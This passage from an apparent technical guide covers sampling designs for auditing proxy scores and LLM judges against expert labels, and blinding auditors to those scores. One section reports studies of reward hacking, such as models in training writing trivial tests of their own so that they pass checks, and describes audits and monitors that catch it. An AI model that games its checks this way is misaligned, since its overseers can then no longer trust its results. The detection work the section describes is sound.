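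A simpler precaution, used in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, is to add half a pass and half a failure to each pilot, so that ten passes out of ten imply a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of zero. Another is to use the pilot only to choose between proportional and estimated Neyman quotas, which Sukhatme and Tang proposed in 1975, according to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026).

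If experts can label items one at a time, the team can keep revising the quotas. Before each label, *TS-Neyman* (2026) draws a plausible variance at random for each stratum, then labels an item from the stratum where the expected improvement is largest. A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible variances, so an occasional high draw can lead to more labels there. The method's efficiency was within 5% of the ideal on one benchmark and within about 15% on another with pass/fail labels.

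### Weighted draws within strata

A team can keep proportional quotas and still favour some items within each stratum. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) does this to estimate a deployed classifier's error rate. Within each stratum, the method draws items with probability proportional to a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, raised to a power α. Each label then gets the usual inverse-probability weight. Setting α to zero gives ordinary stratified sampling.

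They compared this with stratification alone and with *importance sampling*, which uses the weighted draws without strata. An efficiency of 2 means the squared error is half that of a simple random sample with the same number of labels.

| Data and number of labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company data, 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
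| Breast cancer diagnosis, 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs), 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Digits, 80 | not shown | 3.44 | 2.20 |

Combining stratification with importance sampling beats stratification alone only if the weighted draws reduce the variance within strata on average, and it can do worse than importance sampling alone if proportional quotas take labels away from strata that need them. These configurations were also selected from a larger set, so a team that had to choose α and the strata in advance might do less well.

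The gains were largest where errors were very rare, at 0.44% in the company data and 0.99% on MNIST. A random sample of 100 from MNIST would contain about one error, while a weighted sample can contain several. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring, because estimating each stratum's variance would itself take many labels.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* suggests that proportional allocation is often only slightly less accurate than Neyman allocation. It stratified GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, by the model's stated confidence, and drew items at random within each stratum. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true variances. Equal quotas gave an error of 4.56 points,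 worse than the roughly 2.8 points from a simple random sample, because most of the labels went to strata that contained few answers.

The efficiency gain in that audit was therefore about 1.3, far below the best results in the table, but the settings differ. GPT-5.5 was wrong on almost one question in five, so errors weren't hard to find. The strata in the table were also based mainly on features such as predicted class or image brightness, so the score could still add information within each stratum. When Liu and colleagues tried weighted draws within bins already based on the score, with proportional quotas, the effect on squared error ranged from a 5% cut to a 2% rise.

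Other methods replace the quotas with a labeling probability for each item. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the item-level version of Neyman's rule, in which this probability is proportional to the square root of the item's contribution to the variance. Comparing such methods with an unstratified sample can overstate their benefit. Liu and colleagues found that one of them, RobustASI, beat uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems but beat proportional stratified sampling for only four. RobustASI also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels.

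### When to keep the quotas proportional

Proportional allocation is the safer default when a team has no gold labels from a similar pool, and Liu and colleagues recommend it in that case. It requires no guesses about variance and no second round of labeling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that, for one standard bound, it also gives the tightest error guarantee that holds whatever the variances are. Fixed quotas also make the confidence intervals more reliable.

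The case for unequal quotas is strongest when earlier audits used the same judge, rubric and kind of items, and found that some bands varied at least two or three times as much as others. The team can then test the new quotas by drawing repeated samples from the old labels and comparing the errors. Even if the results favour unequal quotas, it is sensible to move only part of the way towards them and to be particularly cautious about cutting the quota of the highest-scoring band. That band may also deserve more than its proportional share of labels for reasons unrelated to variance, such as the harm from acting on a bad answer.

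## Oversampling the highest scores

The highest-scoring band may warrant more than its share of labels even if every band varies equally. People and training algorithms use the proxy to pick high-scoring outputs, and outputs that score too high by mistake are over-represented among these. Errors in the high tail can therefore do more damage than the tail's share of the pool suggests.

How well this argument for oversampling the highest scores holds depends on how the team uses the scores. It applies to *best-of-N selection*, where a system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, and to reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. If the team only reports average scores, this argument gives no reason to oversample the highest ones.

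The second step is a matter of statistics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy score that equals the gold label plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, then

expected gold label at score s = average + (s − average) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, an answer that scores 0.30 above average has an expected gold label only 0.15 above average, so its expected residual is −0.15. For an answer that scores 0.10 above average, the expected residual is −0.05. The over-rating grows with the score even though the noise is the same everywhere. ChatGPT's essay marks from the literacy trial had this pattern.

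So a negative mean residual in the high tail doesn't show that anyone has gamed the proxy. A map from proxy scores to gold units, fitted to earlier labels, would remove this kind of error as long as new answers resemble the ones already labeled. Selection is still useful despite this noise, because higher-scoring answers are better on average, though by less than the proxy suggests.

### What best-of-16 selects

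Let u be an answer's score quantile, so that u = 0.9 marks the start of the top decile. The best of 16 random answers lies below u only if all 16 do, which has probability u^16. The selected answer therefore comes from

- the top decile with probability 1 − 0.9^16 = 81.5%
- the next decile with probability 0.9^16 − 0.8^16 = 15.7%
- the third decile with probability 2.5%
- the other seven deciles with a combined probability of 0.3%.

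This assumes that the 16 answers to a prompt are like random draws from the pool, but all the answers to an easy prompt may score highly. It is then better to rank answers within each prompt, as Gui, Shao and colleagues do in *Whether or Where?* (2026).

Let V(b) be band b's share of the selected answers, just as W(b) is its share of the pool. The mean residual of the selected answers is the sum of V(b) × Δ(b) over all bands. In the running example, that is 0.815 × (−0.20) = −0.163, about eight times the pool's −0.02. If scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the selected answers have an average proxy score of 0.85 and an average gold label of 0.69.

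To estimate this quantity as precisely as possible, the team can use Neyman allocation with V(b) in place of W(b). The standard deviations are equal here, so each decile gets labels in proportion to its use. About 244 of the 300 labels go to the top decile, 47 to the next, 7 to the third and one to the remaining seven combined. The standard error is 0.017, compared with 0.045 for 30 labels per decile. With equal allocation, the team would need about 2,070 labels in total to match the precision of the use-weighted design.

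The shares depend heavily on N. With best-of-4, only 34% of selected answers come from the top decile. With best-of-64, nearly all do, and 47% come from the top 1% of the pool. The top decile is then too coarse a stratum, because 100 labels spread evenly over it would include only about ten from the top 1%. Even with best-of-16, 56% of selected answers come from the top 5%, so a team with enough labels might split the top decile in two.

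If the team already logs the answers it selects, it can skip these calculations and draw a random sample from the log. That sample represents the answers actually selected, whatever N is, but it contains almost no low-scoring answers.

### What extra tail labels cost

A sample that follows best-of-16 use is nearly useless for studying the rest of the pool. Seven deciles would share a single label, and the standard error of the overall mean residual would rise from 0.017 to about 0.21. Most teams want to know about both the pool and the answers they select, so they need an intermediate design. The table shows the effect, in the running example, of giving the top decile more of the 300 labels and splitting the rest equally among the other nine.

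| Labels in top decile | Standard error, top decile | Standard error, overall mean | Standard error, best-of-16 answers | Design effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.0173 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.039 | 0.0179 | 0.033 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.0193 | 0.026 | 1.25 |
| 150 | 0.024 | 0.0222 | 0.023 | 1.64 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.0271 | 0.022 | 2.45 |

Moving from 30 to 100 tail labels cuts the tail's standard error from 0.055 to 0.030 and raises that of the overall mean by about 12%, which is a good trade for a team that acts on high scores. Going from 150 to 200 isn't worthwhile, because it makes the overall mean much less precise and barely improves the estimate for best-of-16 answers, since the second decile has too few labels left.

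The last column is the *design effect*, a term the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under the chosen design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. When the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged, Kish's approximation for n labels with weights w is

design effect = n × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)².

With 100 tail labels, each stands for 100 answers, and each of the other 200 labels stands for 450. The formula gives 300 × 41,500,000 / 100,000² = 1.245. Dividing 300 by this gives an *effective sample size* of 241, so oversampling reduces the precision of the overall mean by as much as losing about 59 labels would. Here 1.245 is the exact variance ratio relative to a proportional stratified sample. Relative to a simple random sample, the ratio is about 1.20, because stratifying recovers a little precision.

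The design effect depends on what the team estimates. For the best-of-16 answers, the proportional design is the one with very unequal weights. Its design effect is 6.9, so its 300 labels give about as much precision as 44 labels drawn at random from the selected answers.

There are two sensible ways to choose a compromise. One is to set a ceiling on the design effect for the overall mean, say 1.25, and give the tail as many labels as that allows. The other is to decide how much each estimate matters. If the pool mean has importance a and the mean of the selected answers has importance 1 − a, the allocation that minimises the weighted sum of their variances makes n(b) proportional to

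σ(b) × √(a × W(b)² + (1 − a) × V(b)²).

With a = 1/2, the top decile gets 136 labels, the next gets 31 and each of the others gets about 17. The standard errors are 0.022 for the pool and 0.023 for the selected answers. Either standard error could be as low as 0.017, but no single allocation achieves that for both.

### How often does the high tail fail?

The study by Gao and colleagues is the classic demonstration that selecting strongly on a proxy can make results worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold labels, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate this model, then used each proxy to pick the best of n answers. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

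They modeled the gold score as d × (α − β × d), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, a measure of how far selection moves the output away from the original model's. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Under the normal-noise model above, the gold score would never have fallen. The proxies must therefore have had more extreme errors than normal noise produces, or errors of another kind.

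Those experiments used GPT-3-era models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the same question with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. That quantity rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under either form the highest gold score rises slowly with more training data.

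Neither study shows how often the tail fails in practice. Gui and colleagues examined this in October 2026, using tasks where software can check the answers. Their measure, *tail excess*, is the share of top-scoring answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. A negative value means the top-scoring answers are correct less often than answers overall.

They applied it to a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 13 reward models. Of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, only six had a negative tail excess in the top eighth of scores. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. For one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at best-of-2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. For three others, every increase in N made the results worse, with total losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

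Gui and colleagues then tested whether an audit could guide the choice of N. They split each task's prompts in half, used one half to measure the tail excess and choose a limit on N, and checked the limit on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests, and a limit clearly helped in nine of them. Tail excess identified these cases well, with an AUC of 0.983. (The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) But ordinary ranking accuracy over all the answers had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was too small to show which measure was better.

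This weakens the case for concentrating on the tail. Failures were rare, and a measure that covers the whole score range detected them about as well as the tail measure did. The reward models that ranked badly at the top mostly ranked badly elsewhere too. The tail measure's one practical advantage is that it shows which values of N are risky.

Tail excess also measures something different from a residual. In the running example, answers in the top decile have an average gold label of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for the pool, so the tail excess is +0.18 and the proxy passes. Best-of-16 does improve the answers, but the team is wrong about how good they are and gains nothing by going beyond about best-of-9. A negative tail excess therefore indicates a severe fault, and its rarity doesn't imply that over-rating in the tail is rare.

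### Aiming audits at a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit an easy-to-run check. On coding problems, for instance, it may write its own trivial tests and pass those. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of more reliable checks to catch such *hacks*. The easy-to-run check is the proxy, and the more reliable one supplies the gold label.

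Li and colleagues used GRPO, a training method that generates a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when few other responses in its group pass. In a group of 16, a hack that is the only pass gets a boost of 3.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for a hack that is one of 12 passes. They therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first.

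In the main experiment, they took a 4-billion-parameter model that was already hacking in about a quarter of its responses to LeetCode programming problems. They trained it for 40 more steps, with a budget that covered a third of the passing responses at each step. Every caught hack received a penalty well below the reward for an honest failure. Over three runs of each design:

- checking the groups with the fewest passes first reduced hacking to almost nothing within about ten steps
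- checking random groups left hacks at 36% to 52% of responses in the last ten steps
- checking random single responses left them at 46% to 56%.

Without any audit, the figure was 53%. The targeted design also used 53% as many labels as the random-group design, because the label budget was a share of the passing responses, and fewer responses passed as hacking disappeared.

The audit budget and the size of the penalty limited how well targeting worked. With a budget of a tenth of the passing responses, hacking stayed above 40% in both runs. When caught hacks received only the ordinary reward for failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46%, no better than the 42% from auditing eight random groups.

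This experiment supports weighting by use more than it supports sampling high scores. Every passing response had the same proxy score, so Li and colleagues couldn't use the score to choose which ones to check. They instead targeted the responses where an undetected error would influence training most.

A sample that targets the highest scores can't measure how common hacking is. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted labels found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of the labels on random groups. Reweighting the sample can't correct this bias, because at any given step many groups had no chance of selection.

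Li and colleagues also tried two corrections based on inverse probabilities, in a second environment where the model solves number puzzles. Both suppressed hacking, but the resulting models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with the targeted audit. Checking every passing response gave accuracy within about two points of the targeted audit, so the lower accuracy came from the noise the corrections added and from how they allocated the checks. Such noise widens the confidence interval in an audit that only measures, but it can change the model when the audit is used in training.

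These results come from two environments, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and short training runs that began after hacking had appeared. The reliable check was software that the experimenters could run on everything. It is not yet known whether the approach works with human experts, who are slow and fallible.

### What a tail-only audit misses

A team that spends all 300 labels on the top decile would measure the mean residual there with a standard error of 0.017, but it would learn nothing about good answers with low scores. If the proxy under-rates the bottom decile by 0.20, best-of-16 almost never returns those answers, so users miss answers that experts would have liked and don't see the error. If the proxy also guides training, the model learns to avoid writing them. If the team instead puts 100 labels in the top decile and spreads the other 200 evenly over the other nine, the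 bottom decile gets 22, enough to put a shift of 0.20 about three standard errors from zero.

A tail-only audit also can't distinguish a tail fault from a general shift, and only the tail fault can change the winner of a best-of-16 contest. To tell them apart, the team needs to estimate the contrast between the high tail and the rest. When the residuals vary equally in both groups, an even split of labels is best and gives the contrast a standard error of 0.035. The standard error is 0.037 with 100 tail labels and 0.058 with 30, so moderate oversampling helps here as well.

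#### Finding out when a fault began

If a model has learned to exploit a judge, the team may want to know when the exploitation started so that they can return to an earlier version. The latest high-scoring outputs are poor evidence of when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single response may look fluent and that the shortcut is visible only when early and late outputs are compared.

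One study trained models against an LLM judge that gave a bonus for a planted feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and also recorded the judge's score without the bonus. It dated the start of hacking to the point where the two scores had moved apart and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. In six training runs, this happened between steps 68 and 478.

An LLM agent that could compare outputs across the whole run detected hacking in all six runs without seeing the bonus. Its dates differed from the reference dates by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately detected hacking in only three runs, and showing one of them the proxy scores didn't help. The agent also had analysis tools the monitors lacked, so access to earlier outputs may not explain the whole difference. But general-purpose coding agents with the same logs also detected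 hacking in every run, though they dated it less accurately.

High-scoring outputs are still worth labeling, since the reference dates rely on them, but the labels have to cover more than one period, which reduces precision. If a team splits 100 tail labels equally between an old version and a new one, the difference between their mean residuals has a standard error of 0.06, twice that of a mean residual estimated from all 100 together.

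#### Scores that nobody has reached yet

An audit of today's high scores may miss errors that would matter under stronger selection. Suppose the proxy is sound except in the top 0.1% of scores. Best-of-16 picks an answer from that region 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. A team that spreads 100 labels evenly over the top decile should expect only one to fall in the faulty region.

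Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. A fault confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a pool can't show that selection will keep working when N is larger than the pool. In one of their simulations, where the noise had slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, the quality of the selected answer was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

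After training, the new model may also produce kinds of answers that the old pool didn't contain, and no allocation of the current labels can cover those. The team needs new tail labels whenever it increases N substantially or retrains the model.

### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors have sampled by importance for more than sixty years. An auditor may have to judge whether the recorded total of thousands of unpaid invoices is badly wrong by examining only a few of them. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the usual method, *monetary-unit sampling*, to Kenneth Stringer of Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it in 1963.

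The auditor treats every recorded dollar as a unit. If the invoices add up to $1 million and the auditor wants 100 selections, they line the invoices up end to end and pick every 10,000th dollar, then examine the invoice that contains it. A $2,000 invoice has a 20% chance of selection and a $500 invoice has a 5% chance. The auditor examines every invoice above $10,000 separately.

For each selected invoice, the auditor records the *taint*, which is the overstatement divided by the recorded value. The average taint of the selected dollars, multiplied by the recorded total, estimates the total error. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* gives an example with five items worth $2,000 in all, of which $280 is error. The average taint is 30% per item but 14% per dollar, because the only item that is entirely wrong is worth just $100. The 14% figure matters to someone relying on the total.

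Large items also contain errors more often. In a set of audits of money owed by customers, the median error rate was 2.4% of items but 4.0% of dollars. The researchers had chosen audits with many errors, so typical rates are probably lower. But the average size of an error was unrelated to the item's value, so these audits only partly resemble a proxy that over-rates high scores most.

The method suits errors of overstatement. An inflated value raises an item's chance of selection, just as an inflated proxy score would if the team sampled by score. An understated item is less likely to be selected, and one recorded at zero never is. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, warns that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they might sample shipping documents.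 The equivalent for a proxy score is to sample answers rejected for their low scores.

A team that borrows the method should replace dollar value with how often each output would be used, not with its proxy score. In the running example, sampling in proportion to the score would give the top decile only about 52 of the 300 labels, compared with the 244 that best-of-16 use implies. Dollars also have a real zero and add up to the total that the auditor cares about, whereas the scores from many reward models have no meaningful zero. Adding a constant to every such score would change the sample without changing the proxy's ranking.

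The more general principle is to sample in proportion to the harm an error could do. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes election audits in which a ballot batch's chance of selection is proportional to the largest error it could contain, and notes that in financial auditing this bound is the recorded value. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) considers an auditor who also has AI predictions of which transactions are wrong. The auditor estimates the misstated fraction of the total value, weighting each transaction by its share of the money. This fraction has the same form as a use-weighted residual, except that overstatements and understatements add up instead of cancelling.

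AS 2315 also calls for examining all items of certain kinds, such as those whose possible error could alone exceed what the auditor can tolerate. A team can likewise check all of the few answers that it shows to very large numbers of people. The standard requires that every item subject to sampling have an opportunity to be selected, so sampling only the highest scores in the pool would violate it.

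Financial auditors also distrust ordinary confidence intervals when errors are rare. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports calculations for accounts in which 1% of items are overstated. With random samples of 100 items, the true total error was above the upper limit of a nominal 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Many samples contain no errors, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. The same can happen in the high tail when gold labels are pass or fail and experts fail only a few of the answers that the proxy passed. Stringer's method, designed for this problem, gives an upper limit above zero even when every sampled item is correct.

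## Blinding auditors to the proxy score

An audit of a well-chosen sample still gives a wrong answer if the auditors' labels are biased towards the proxy scores they are checking. *Blinding* means hiding the proxy score, and anything that reveals it, from the auditors. Similarly, in clinical trials, the people who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received.

### What to hide

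Auditors need the answer, the prompt, the rubric and any reference material. The team should hide everything in this table.

| Hide | Because |
| --- | --- |
| The proxy score | it gives the auditor a number to start from |
| The judge's explanation | it directs attention to some faults and not others, and usually implies the score |
| The score stratum | "top decile" is almost as informative as 0.86 |
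| The reason for selection | someone who knows that an answer is a suspected error will look for one |
| The model's identity | auditors expect more of some models than of others |
| Other auditors' labels | a second label adds little if it follows the first |

Blinding fails if auditors can infer the score from small clues, such as a queue sorted by score, a file name that contains the stratum, or a tag reading "sent without review". It is safest to have someone who does no labelling prepare the queue, with random item numbers in random order.

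Hiding the model's identity matters most when the audit compares systems. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people a language model and described it as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Before using it, people given the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those given the unflattering one. A smaller gap remained after three tasks, although the description made no difference to the quality of the work. These people rated a whole model, so the effect on an auditor who rates single answers against a rubric may be smaller. But even a small effect could matter. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, experts scored system B 0.04 above system A, so an auditor who marked A up by 0.04 for its reputation would erase that lead.

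Blinding is separate from random selection, which determines which answers the auditors label. Even in a perfectly random sample, the proxy scores can influence the labels if auditors see them. Blinding also differs from independence, which depends on whether auditors have a stake in the result, helped build the proxy, or talk to one another while labelling. Both outside experts and employees can label with or without seeing the scores.

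Auditors are easier to blind when they are independent. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed 125 clinical trials in which some of the people involved knew the treatments and someone had to assess the outcome. Fifteen of the 21 trials with independent assessors reported blind assessment, compared with six of the 25 that relied on the patients' own carers or physicians. Half of the 125 trials gave no information about whether assessors were blinded, so an audit report should describe what the auditors could see.

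### What anchoring does to the measured divergence

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one. The usual explanation is that people start from that number and adjust too little. Language models may do something similar. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied LLM judges that could see earlier scores and concluded that these scores compromise the judges' independence. If auditors use a model to help them, the team should therefore hide the proxy score from the model too.

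A simple way to represent anchoring is to suppose that an auditor who would have given the label Y moves a fraction a of the way towards the proxy score S:

label given = Y + a × (S − Y)

measured residual = label given − S = (1 − a) × (Y − S).

With a = 0.3, every residual shrinks by 30%.

Suppose the proxy over-rates answers by 0.06 on average and the equivalence margin is 0.05, so the proxy should fail. With anchored labels, the measured gap shrinks to 0.042, which is inside the margin, so buying more labels makes a wrong pass more likely. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 before anchoring, the proxy passes the equivalence test about 16% of the time with 300 anchored labels and 80% of the time with 4,300. With blind labels, it would pass about 1% of the time with 300 and almost never with 4,300.

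A test for any divergence doesn't reveal the problem. If all the residuals shrink by 30%, their mean and standard deviation fall by the same proportion, so the test's power doesn't change, but the audit understates the divergence by 30%. In the running example, with 30 labels in the top decile, the shift would be estimated as −0.14 instead of −0.20, with a standard error of 0.038 instead of 0.055. Either way, the shift is about 3.7 standard errors from zero.

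Power does fall if some of the scatter comes from the auditors' own inconsistency and doesn't shrink when they see the score. In the extreme case, none of the scatter shrinks, so the mean residual falls by 30% while the standard deviation stays at 0.3. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the mean residual, so it roughly doubles (1/0.7² ≈ 2). The test of the overall mean in the running example would then take about 3,700 labels instead of 1,800. If only half the variance shrinks, the number of labels rises by a factor of about 1.5.

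Comparisons between systems suffer more, because anchoring pulls the measured gap towards the proxy's gap instead of towards zero:

measured gap = (1 − a) × (gold-label gap) + a × (proxy gap).

In the reversed-ranking example, A leads by 0.04 on the proxy score and B leads by 0.04 in the experts' judgment. With a = 0.3, B's measured lead is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.016. Even if the scatter also shrinks, the team needs about three times as many labels to detect this lead as it would to detect a lead of 0.04. With a = 0.5, B's measured lead is zero.

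Weighting and score-based correction don't help because both treat the labels as correct. The team could divide the mean residual by 1 − a if it knew a, but a may vary between auditors and between answers. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* likewise concludes that no analysis can reliably remove the bias from an unblinded trial's data.

Measuring a, the degree of anchoring, would take an experiment in which auditors see the proxy scores for a random half of the answers. In the top decile, 30% anchoring moves the average label by 0.06. Detecting that shift takes about 290 answers in each half, which together are nearly twice the team's budget. Comparing the spread of the residuals takes only about 60 answers in each half, but it works only if anchoring reduces that spread. Hiding the score takes almost no effort by comparison.

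### How far people move

The 30% in these calculations is only an illustration, and the shift can be larger. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted on the screen.

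The crowd chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed when it saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the form, when it did. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 tags against both sets of crowd labels. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and wrongly added tags, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Llama 3.1's tags were also unchanged, but their score rose from 0.44 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions.

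The content of the labels also changed. One tag was for people who based their vaccine decisions on data. The crowd applied it to four excerpts unaided and to 19 with GPT-4's list.

The suggestions also didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds on average unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's tags, although the assisted versions included an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Most groups with suggestions felt more confident in their answers, so an auditor's confidence is not evidence that they avoided anchoring.

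These figures probably overstate what would happen in an expert audit. The annotators were crowdworkers, the task was deliberately ambiguous, and they agreed only moderately with one another even before seeing suggestions. Some of GPT-4's tags may have been good ones that the unaided annotators missed. Majority voting also magnifies individual shifts. If five people vote and each person's chance of choosing a tag rises from 40% to 65%, the chance that a majority chooses it rises from 32% to 76%.

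#### Radiologists shown AI readings

Experiments with radiologists come closer to an expert audit. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced, 25% for moderately experienced and 46% for very experienced radiologists.

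Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the 80% includes any help from correct suggestions, and the drop doesn't measure a change from unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system's findings and once without. At sites where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was none in 63% of unaided readings but only 23% of assisted ones. For very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both with and without the AI. That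 group had only three members and 30 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe, because of the possible legal consequences. Even an auditor with a firm opinion might hesitate to contradict a score on the record. Anchoring can also change how carefully people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity to cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly cleared the image. Eye tracking showed they spent less time looking at the cancers.

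The AI also helped in some of these studies. In the aneurysm experiment, inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the real aneurysms unaided and all of them with assistance, and reading times fell by about a quarter overall. That trade-off may be worthwhile in ordinary clinical work but not in an audit, because the labels are useful only where they can differ from the proxy. An auditor who always copies the proxy produces residuals of zero even where the proxy is wrong.

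### Evidence from clinical trials

The best comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors come from clinical trials in which both judged the same outcome, because the patients and treatments are then the same. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) collected the results in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has improved, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36%, measured as an odds ratio (95% interval 4% to 57%). For subjective ratings on a scale, they exaggerated it by 0.23 standard deviations.

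Page and colleagues also pooled four studies that had analysed objective and subjective outcomes together. The ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), so there was no sign of exaggeration on average, possibly because assessors have little room to misjudge an objective outcome such as death. These studies also compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, and the two groups may differ in other respects.

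Newer evidence suggests a smaller effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found an exaggeration of 14% (8% to 19%) in comparisons within trials and 18% in comparisons between trials. The only estimate adjusted for other features of trial design showed no exaggeration, but they rated its certainty as very low. Moustgaard and colleagues analysed 142 sets of pooled trials and concluded that concern about unblinded trials may have been overstated, as discussed in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, a paper on exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome.

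*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes in either direction and by an unpredictable amount. It found no clear difference between subjective and objective outcomes.

The comparison with audits is imperfect because an assessor who knows the treatment may hope that it works, whereas an auditor sees a specific score and may not care whether it is right. The auditor's bias should be easier to predict, since it moves towards the displayed score. But the distinction between subjective and objective outcomes probably applies to audits too. Seeing the score can easily influence rubric ratings of helpfulness or clarity, but it has almost no effect on a label that records whether code passed its tests.

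Results from a more objective labelling task fit this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checking an AI system's readings of tables of emissions data showed only a weak tendency to leave its errors uncorrected. This tendency was stronger among those who viewed AI favourably, and these annotators were also less accurate overall.

### The case for showing the score

Some teams deliberately show auditors the score. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well small AI models inspect industrial products for defects, with GPT-5 judging their answers. To validate the judge, five experts reviewed 370 of its verdicts. They saw a reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation, and marked whether they agreed with the verdict. They agreed 93.8% of the time.

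Arunan and colleagues acknowledged that blind scoring minimises anchoring, but rejected it because each answer needed five related scores, which is tiring and repetitive. Tired experts give worse labels, and a sample small enough to keep them fresh might be too small to be useful. As a safeguard, they chose experts who had not helped to prepare the reference answers.

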